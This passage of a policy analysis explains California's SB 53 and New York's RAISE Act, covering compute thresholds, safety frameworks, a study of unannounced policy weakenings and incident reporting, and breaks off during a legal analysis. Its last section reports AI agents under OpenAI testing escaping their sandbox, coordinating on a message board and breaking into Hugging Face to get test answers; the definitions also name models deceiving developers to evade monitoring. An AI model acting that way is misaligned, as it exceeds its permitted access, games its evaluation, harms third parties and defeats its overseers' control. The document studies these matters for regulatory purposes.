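# California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: compulsory disclosure by frontier AI developers to state governments

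## How two states came to require reports from AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are the first US state laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk. Both apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and send the state confidential summaries of the risks they find in their own use of their models. All frontier developers must report certain serious incidents. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a thorough rewrite of it in March 2026.

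Both laws respond to the fact that developers know far more about their models than governments do. A developer runs the tests, watches its own staff use the model for months before release and sees what goes wrong, while officials see only the finished product and what the company has written about it. An expert group that Newsom convened in 2024 drew a parallel with the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, repeats that parallel and adds that model cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model, vary so much in detail that one model can look safer than another when only the documentation differs.

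Until 2026, US officials learned mostly what developers chose to share. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, points out that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to test their models and adopt safety protocols. These promises were voluntary. In the findings that open the final RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), legislators accepted that the major developers already published frameworks, but found the information too uneven to protect the public and concluded that disclosure had to be mandatory and standardised.

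The federal government did have an AI safety institute, a body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, usually by agreement with the developer. It started as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom on behalf of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Lehane (2025) wrote that the company had "committed" to work with CAISI on evaluations of capabilities that bear on national security. Such an institute may learn things that no state office could find out for itself, but it depends on the company's consent.

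Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI when the two states acted, but it could still override their laws through federal preemption. In the summer of 2025, a budget bill included a provision to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

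California's first attempt, Wiener's SB 1047, would have required much more than disclosure. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a safety protocol and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, keep the results and put reasonable safeguards in place. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

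An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have set the auditing standards. The attorney general, who enforces state law in the courts, could have asked for unredacted copies of the safety records. If a model had caused death, injury or property damage, or put public safety in imminent danger, the developer would have faced a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

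Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. He still saw a role for California, and allowed that a California-only approach might well be warranted while Congress did nothing.

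Despite his complaint about size, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. This suggests that his real objection was to the duties rather than to the choice of models.

After the veto, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Its final report, published on 17 June 2025, called for a "trust, but verify" approach and did not endorse any particular bill. It recommended that developers disclose their internal risk assessments and that the state collect incident reports, which would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. It also stressed independent evaluation and recommended that legislators consider protecting employees who report dangers even where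 no law has been broken.

At that point SB 53 only protected whistleblowers at AI companies and proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups. On 9 July 2025 Wiener announced amendments that made it a transparency bill, requiring the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and to report critical incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. He presented the amendments as a way to write the companies' voluntary commitments into law, so that companies that kept them would not be at a disadvantage to those that didn't.

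The Assembly's privacy committee passed the bill 10–0. The Senate had earlier passed it 37–0, but that was before the Assembly's amendments, so the vote is poor evidence of how senators felt about compulsory reporting. Amendments of 5 September narrowed the bill again. They removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. Developers would no longer have to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, but would send confidential summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which would now also receive incident reports.

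The Assembly committee observed that the audit requirement, since removed, had been consistent with the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Without it, much of the verification depends on whistleblowers, the ban on false statements and any outside evaluators a developer chooses to hire. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which traces how the bill developed from SB 1047, lists other provisions that had been dropped by the time Newsom signed it: the shutdown capability, the duties before training, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the fines tied to computing cost.

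### New York: the RAISE Act

New York started from a text much closer to SB 1047. Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the first draft, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), on 5 March 2025. It required developers to have an outside firm audit them every year and to publish the auditor's report. It also barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, protected employees and contractors who raised concerns, and capped fines at 5% of total training compute cost for a first violation and 15% for later ones.

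Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025, after the audit and the employee protections had been removed. The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It kept the ban on unreasonably risky releases and allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction as well as fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Two later summaries of this version, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* and eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, wrongly list a third-party audit among the duties.

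Instead of vetoing a bill or accepting it as written, a New York governor can sign it on the understanding that legislators will then pass a chapter amendment, which makes changes they have negotiated with her. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul proposed to replace the whole RAISE Act with California's exact wording, and legislators bargained some stronger terms back in. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, which faulted the June text for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the bill on 19 December 2025. The amendment (S8828 in the Senate, A9449 in the Assembly) cleared its second chamber on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

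The legislators made modest gains. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's maximum fine rises to $3 million for a repeat violation, though Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can write further rules, including new reporting requirements.

The table compares early and final versions of each bill. For California, the early version is SB 53 as the Assembly committee first passed it, since SB 1047 was a separate bill.

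| Provision | SB 53, early | SB 53, final | RAISE Act, March 2025 | RAISE Act, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | From 2030 | None | Every year | None |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | None | None | Yes | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | Employees and contractors | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | 5% of compute cost; 15% for repeats | $1 million; $3 million for repeats |
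| Test for a "large" developer | Revenue over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million | Compute spending over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summary to the state | No duty | Confidential summary to the state |

"Watered down" fairly describes most of these rows, but not the last. The rewrite of the RAISE Act added the confidential summaries and a public report for each new model, which the June text did not require. It also extended incident reporting to smaller frontier developers and lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50. On paper, New York will therefore receive some information that its legislature did not originally ask for.

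The June text let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division demand a developer's safety protocol with almost nothing redacted. Under the final version, the developer can redact what it publishes and keeps the full copy for five years, but the state has no express right to see that copy.

### Who supported the bills, and who opposed them

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Labour unions and many AI safety organisations backed it, as did one frontier developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not think one would come soon enough to keep pace with AI development. In its letter to legislators, Anthropic said that the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did, and warned that without a legal minimum, competition could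 push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. That is probably the best argument for making a voluntary practice compulsory, because it holds even if every company is currently behaving well. Anthropic was less favourable towards SB 1047, whose "prescriptive technical mandates" it contrasted with the new bill.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, both industry associations, opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. These three wrote jointly that a $1 million fine was too much for what might be a paperwork error, and that companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also doubted that Cal OES could keep the internal-use summaries safe from hackers and foreign governments. The committee's staff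 warned that some groups may not have had time to revise their positions after the September changes.

Their most interesting objection was that the bill covered too few developers. A revenue test would miss a small company that built a dangerous model, they argued, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The governor's expert working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. Legislators instead narrowed the bill's coverage by raising the revenue threshold fivefold. They still required smaller frontier developers to report incidents, and they told the California Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027.

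OpenAI's position is less clear. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. The company's August 2025 letter to Newsom, often cited as proof, never mentions SB 53, and OpenAI does not appear on the committee's list of registered opponents. In the letter, Lehane asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI had already committed to work with CAISI and had announced that it would sign the European code. Had California agreed, the company could have met its state obligations through these voluntary arrangements, and the state might have received no reports from it. That would have defeated the main purpose of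 SB 53, so it seems fair to say that OpenAI opposed the bill's approach, although the letter does not show that it declared opposition to the bill itself.

OpenAI has since changed its position. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added costs could protect established firms from newer competitors, but that the safeguards might be necessary anyway.

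In New York, the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, argued that AI could flourish while the largest companies kept a safety plan. A coalition opposed the bill in a letter that appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The signatories called the yearly audits and pre-release checks barriers to new entrants, and said that developers might even need approval before launching a model. The March draft did not require approval. Developers would judge for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could sue afterwards.

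The coalition had a stronger case in objecting that developers would be held responsible for other people's misuse of their models, because the draft did attribute harm from such misuse to a developer whose activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The June text narrowed that rule to misuse the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, and the final version has no equivalent rule. Outside checking may return, because Gounardes has introduced another bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, under which third parties would verify that large developers comply with their own frameworks.

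SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and California's channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries are open. The RAISE Act's duties begin on 1 January 2027, so until then a frontier developer must file these reports only with California.

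## Who must publish, and what the published documents contain

New York took most of its definitions from California, so from 2027 the same test will determine which developers are covered in both states in almost every case. The test considers the type of model first, then the amount of computing used to develop it, and then the developer's revenue.

### Which developers the laws cover

The model must be a foundation model, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as an AI model trained on broad data, built for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. A system that only predicts protein structures would probably fall outside the definition, however much computing power its developer used.

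A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (extra training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training in which the model earns rewards for good results) or other material modification. A model that starts below the threshold can therefore become a frontier model after enough extra training.

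Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. Both statutes count computing that the developer "intends to use", so the duties can begin during training. They also refer to computing that the person has used, so a company that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it lightly probably doesn't qualify, although neither statute addresses that case directly.

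A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its parent. All their revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI, so a small laboratory inside a big corporation is a large frontier developer. Money raised from investors is not revenue, so a startup that has raised billions but sold little is not a large developer. Most of the duties fall on large developers, and neither law sets a fine for smaller ones.

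| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Include summaries of risk assessments in that report | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state internal-use summaries | No | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
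| Make no materially false statement about following its framework | No | Yes |

New York narrows this coverage in ways that California does not. Under the final text from the New York State Senate, the RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium. It also defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so a government agency that trained a frontier model would not be covered.

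The territorial limit probably excludes few models, since any chatbot that New Yorkers can use is deployed partly in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the limit could protect the law from challenges under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade. SB 53 has no such limit, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 may therefore apply to developers outside California.

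### What the compute threshold measures

A developer can estimate the computing for a training run with a standard formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns from. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. The count includes only active parameters, the ones the model uses for a given token.

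For a hypothetical model with one trillion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is above the threshold, so both laws would cover the model.

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only about 49 billion of them to process each token. Training it on the same 20 trillion tokens would take about 5.9 × 10^24 operations, or 6% of the threshold. Reaching 10^26 would take about 340 trillion tokens. We can't tell from these estimates whether Mistral is covered, because they leave out reinforcement learning and other later training, which also count.

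The example shows that the threshold measures how much computing a developer used, which is only loosely related to a model's size and may be a poor guide to what the model can do. Two models with about a trillion parameters each can differ twentyfold in training compute. If engineers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing, a dangerous model could stay below the threshold. Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, and the legislature acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

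Still, compute has the practical advantage that a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has tested it. Compute is much harder for outsiders to check, because they need the number of active parameters and training tokens, and a developer may publish neither. California has told its Department of Technology to consider early certainty for developers and verification by outsiders in its yearly review of the definitions.

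### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The two laws define catastrophic risk in the same way, and the definition determines what the published documents have to cover. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or damage or destroy property to a value above $1 billion. It must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

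- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statutes exclude information already available elsewhere in much the same form. The other source must not itself be a foundation model, so a developer cannot rely on the fact that a competitor's chatbot gives the same instructions. The statutes also exclude lawful activities of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage, so a market crash that wiped out $1 billion of a company's value would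 not meet the test on that basis alone.

Some serious harms fall outside this definition. If a criminal directs a model through every step of a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage, the attack does not fit the second category because a human is supervising, and it fits none of the categories unless the model also escapes someone's control. Human supervision makes no difference when a model gives expert help with a biological weapon. The single-incident rule also excludes a thousand separate frauds that cost $2 million each, even though their total is twice the threshold. Developers may address such harms in their frameworks, but the laws do not require it.

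### What developers must publish

The frontier AI framework is a standing document about the company's methods. A large frontier developer must put it on its website and explain in it how the company deals with ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them;
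3. applying safeguards in light of those tests;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the parameters that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering;
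8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

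The two states require frameworks to cover the same topics, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Morrison Foerster describes the requirements as "identical", but a general statement of principles might satisfy California's wording and not New York's. A company that wants one document for both states would be wise to write it to meet New York's requirements.

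Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A developer can put all of this in its model card, which some companies call a system card.

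These duties leave the developer a lot of discretion. It must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it may lawfully report that none were. It also sets its own test for when a model is substantially modified (item 6 above), and so decides when an update needs a new report. A model that the company only uses internally, or gives to others mainly for development or evaluation, needs no transparency report. The public may therefore learn nothing about a powerful model in the months before its release, when the state depends on the confidential internal-use summaries.

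### The duty to follow one's own framework

Neither law specifies how safe a model must be. Each developer chooses its own capability thresholds, tests and safeguards. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require it to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing those choices, so it has a legal duty to follow what it publishes. A developer that promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons and then skips the test breaks the law even if the model is harmless, but skipping the test is legal if the developer never promised it. Critics have already accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

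*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, traces the practice of publishing safety frameworks to Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies later adopted similar documents, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "very light-touch". That is fair for the substance of the rules, but a large developer that breaks its framework now faces a fine as well as the embarrassment of breaking a voluntary policy.

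Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they have followed their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could still be a violation.

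The ban probably affects transparency reports more than frameworks. A report that outside experts tested a model for a particular danger and found nothing can be checked against records and witnesses, while a sentence such as "we take biological risk seriously" is hard to prove false. The ban is also wider than the framework duty because it covers statements outside the documents that the laws require, such as a misleading claim in an interview or a voluntary safety policy, which could violate it.

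Developers may redact their published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must explain what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows. No official approves the redactions beforehand. Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, and if the attorney general sued, the state could probably obtain it through pretrial discovery.

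Leaving information out is easier than redacting it, because the transparency report only has to contain summaries and the framework only has to describe the company's methods. A developer that leaves a sensitive test result out of the published document doesn't have to redact it or explain the omission, provided that what remains isn't misleading.

### The frameworks that companies have published

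Anthropic was the first major developer to show how it would comply. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported. According to Anthropic, the document covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It describes capability tiers for these risks and explains the company's safeguards, how it protects model weights and how it responds to incidents. A later summary by Anthropic adds harmful manipulation, a risk the statutes don't list.

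Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its compliance framework. The February version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is explicitly voluntary and includes a safety roadmap, risk reports and procedures for external review. Anthropic says it uses the policy to set out what best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. If the compliance framework is the one that counts under SB 53, the attorney general could fine Anthropic for failing to follow it, but probably not merely for departing from the voluntary policy. Only the ban on false statements would clearly cover both documents.

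For other companies, the best comparison is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' safety policies and examined how seven of those developers had revised theirs. For each commitment in an old version, Zhu recorded whether the company had strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it in the new one. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for instance, the scope of a commitment, the event that triggers it or the choice between "must" and "may". Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed the change.

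The table gives Zhu's results for five revisions made in 2026. Zhu counts a change as clearly announced if the company's account identifies the commitment, or the group of commitments it belongs to, and the direction of the change.

| Policy and versions | Company's account of the changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Share not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
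| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose explanation | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List of changes | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List of changes | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | List of changes | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | None | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |

Meta added far more commitments than it loosened, and Google DeepMind strengthened more than it weakened. Anthropic's row refers to its voluntary policy. The company explained at length why it was loosening promises that had not depended on what competitors did, but it did not list the individual changes. For example, it dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards without identifying that change. It also moved its commitments on security audits to a compliance document without telling readers where they had gone.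 Zhu groups such moves with weakenings, although a promise that moves into the framework required by SB 53 would gain legal force.

OpenAI is missing from the table because the last revision that Zhu traced, version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, came before SB 53 took effect. In the previous version, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". Version 2 replaced this promise with a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and the company's list of twelve changes didn't mention this one. The clause would probably satisfy SB 53, which requires a framework to describe the company's approach to outside assessment but doesn't require the company to have any outside assessment done.

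xAI published no account of any of the four revisions that Zhu traced. By the time of the latest, in June 2026, California required large developers to justify material modifications to their frameworks. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law. The statute does not define "material modification", and a company can use a different document for compliance, as Anthropic does. But if this policy is xAI's framework under SB 53, it is hard to see how a revision that loosened 24 commitments needed no justification.

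Companies did not clearly announce 64% of the material changes in the eight revisions that came with some account of what had changed. They hinted at about half of these by naming the type of commitment affected, but didn't mention the rest, 30% of all material changes, even in general terms. They did not clearly announce 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Zhu doesn't infer that companies hid the weakening on purpose, since the people who write these accounts may be keener to describe new safeguards.

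These figures depend on fine judgements. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help code the changes, and no other person coded them independently. Coding by two further Claude models often differed from the final coding on whether an announcement was clear or only partial, but matched it 94% of the time on whether the company had mentioned a change at all. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure.

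SB 53 does not appear to have made revisions easier to follow so far. The share of changes not clearly announced was 60% in revisions before 1 January 2026 and 67% in those after it. The later figure is still 66% without Anthropic's voluntary policy and the policy of Naver, a South Korean company that the law may not cover. There are too few revisions to tell what effect the law had.

### Do self-written rules reward vagueness?

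Developers can be fined for breaking the promises they publish, so a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to replace "must" with "may" and numbers with adjectives. Google DeepMind's framework once set a warning threshold for AI that was speeding up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. A later version refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". According to Zhu, the company's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the new wording is harder to apply and enforce.

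The required topics offer some protection, since a company cannot leave out risks from internal use, for example. But a document can address all ten in general language. The nonprofit METR (2025) has published an example framework, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice, with sample wording and blanks for a developer to fill in. METR cautions that the example is not necessarily what it considers a good framework. A company could take its headings from a document like this without deciding how much risk it will accept.

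Most companies have not stated publicly how much risk they would accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that developers' frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike in aviation or nuclear power. The state laws do not require such a limit either. They call for capability thresholds, which specify when a company should act but not what chance of disaster would be too high. A developer could openly adopt a very high tolerance for risk and still comply.

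Defenders of the laws can reply that legislators did not know what the right standard would be. Anthropic argues that rules should not lock in technical methods that may soon stop making sense, and legislators would have had to keep rewriting any detailed tests they put in SB 53. Publication also lets others judge a weak framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that rigorous public assessment helps regulators find gaps that need new rules, investors judge their exposure to AI risks, and businesses that build on a model see what liabilities they might inherit. A vague framework could then cost a company money or lead to stricter regulation. But that depends on someone doing the assessments, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks as limited, with no standardised audits.

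GovAI defends looser promises on different grounds. It concludes in its analysis of Anthropic's February 2026 revision that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. This is a good argument against treating every weakened promise as a loss for safety, but it is less persuasive when the company doesn't clearly say which promises it has weakened. In its post on the compliance framework, Anthropic had praised SB 53 because it meant that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months after that post, the company announced that it was loosening its voluntary policy, but it did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes, even in general terms.

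In Zhu's data, companies weakened, removed or moved 78% of the existing commitments they changed in revisions before 2026, and 72% in later revisions. Companies were therefore already loosening their promises when these were voluntary, and the data do not show the increase one would expect after the law took effect if legal liability were making companies vaguer. The largest loosening of 2026 was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, where SB 53 imposed no fine for breaking a promise. Liability may still encourage companies to keep their most ambitious promises in documents that the law doesn't enforce.

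These laws cannot turn a weak framework into a strong one, so that part of the objection is correct. The prediction that companies will respond by promising less has less support, although a few revisions in nine months are limited evidence.

Zhu proposes a more modest reform that would make weakened promises easier to spot. Developers would list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. At present, they must explain why they changed the framework, but they can do so without identifying each change. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for most revisions of its voluntary policy, though not for the largest one. Its compliance framework has a list of changes, but readers cannot check the list against the three earlier versions because the company has removed them from its website. New York's new office could probably require Zhu's proposed list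 by regulation, because the RAISE Act allows it to add publication requirements. SB 53 gives no California agency a similar power, so the legislature would have to amend the law.

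## Which incidents must be reported, and the Hugging Face case

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES and, from 2027, to New York's new office. The definition of such an incident had its first public test in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI attacked another company and California officials concluded that the attack did not have to be reported.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

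California's SB 53 lists four kinds of reportable event. The chapter amendment to New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has essentially the same list.

| Kind of incident | Must there be injury or damage? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes: apparently more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
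| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes: death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

The harm that makes an incident reportable depends on its type. For stolen weights or loss of control, even a minor injury to one person is enough. For a catastrophic risk that materialises, the statutes don't explicitly require the harm to reach the full threshold, but an injury to one person would hardly show that a risk of mass casualties had materialised.

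These requirements leave gaps. If a foreign government copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under these laws until somebody was hurt. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the model's deception met the conditions in the last row of the table, because loss of control requires an injury and a catastrophic risk requires more than $1 billion in damage.

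### Deadlines and contents

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but SB 53 doesn't define discovery. New York allows 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), that period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The text isn't quite explicit about whether the earlier of these applies, but if it does, a company can't extend the deadline by keeping its investigation open.

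Both states give a developer 24 hours to report a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The report goes to whichever authority is appropriate, which may be the police rather than the office that receives ordinary reports. But the rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a model got loose in a hospital's network and could shut down its ventilators at any moment, the loss of control would not count as one until a patient was harmed. Before that, these laws would require no warning unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the statutes describe.

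The report itself can be very brief. Both states ask for four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A developer that learns more after filing may amend the report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel. California also encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, but New York's text does not mention such reports.

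### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could find and exploit security flaws. Agents running on these models escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the test answers. OpenAI had not told them to do so.

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and on 16 July announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the company that day. OpenAI made a public announcement on 21 July. About 1,200 agents had found a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site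 Mission Local. In an August technical report, OpenAI said the agents had obtained some of Hugging Face's credentials and internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Did SB 53 require a report?

Nobody was injured, which rules out the statute's categories for stolen weights and loss of control, even though OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense. The damage was far below $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialised. The remaining category, deception of the developer, is the only one that requires no harm.

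In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI shortly after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered each element of that category separately. They found that the incident might satisfy any one of them, but that it was far from clear that it satisfied them all.

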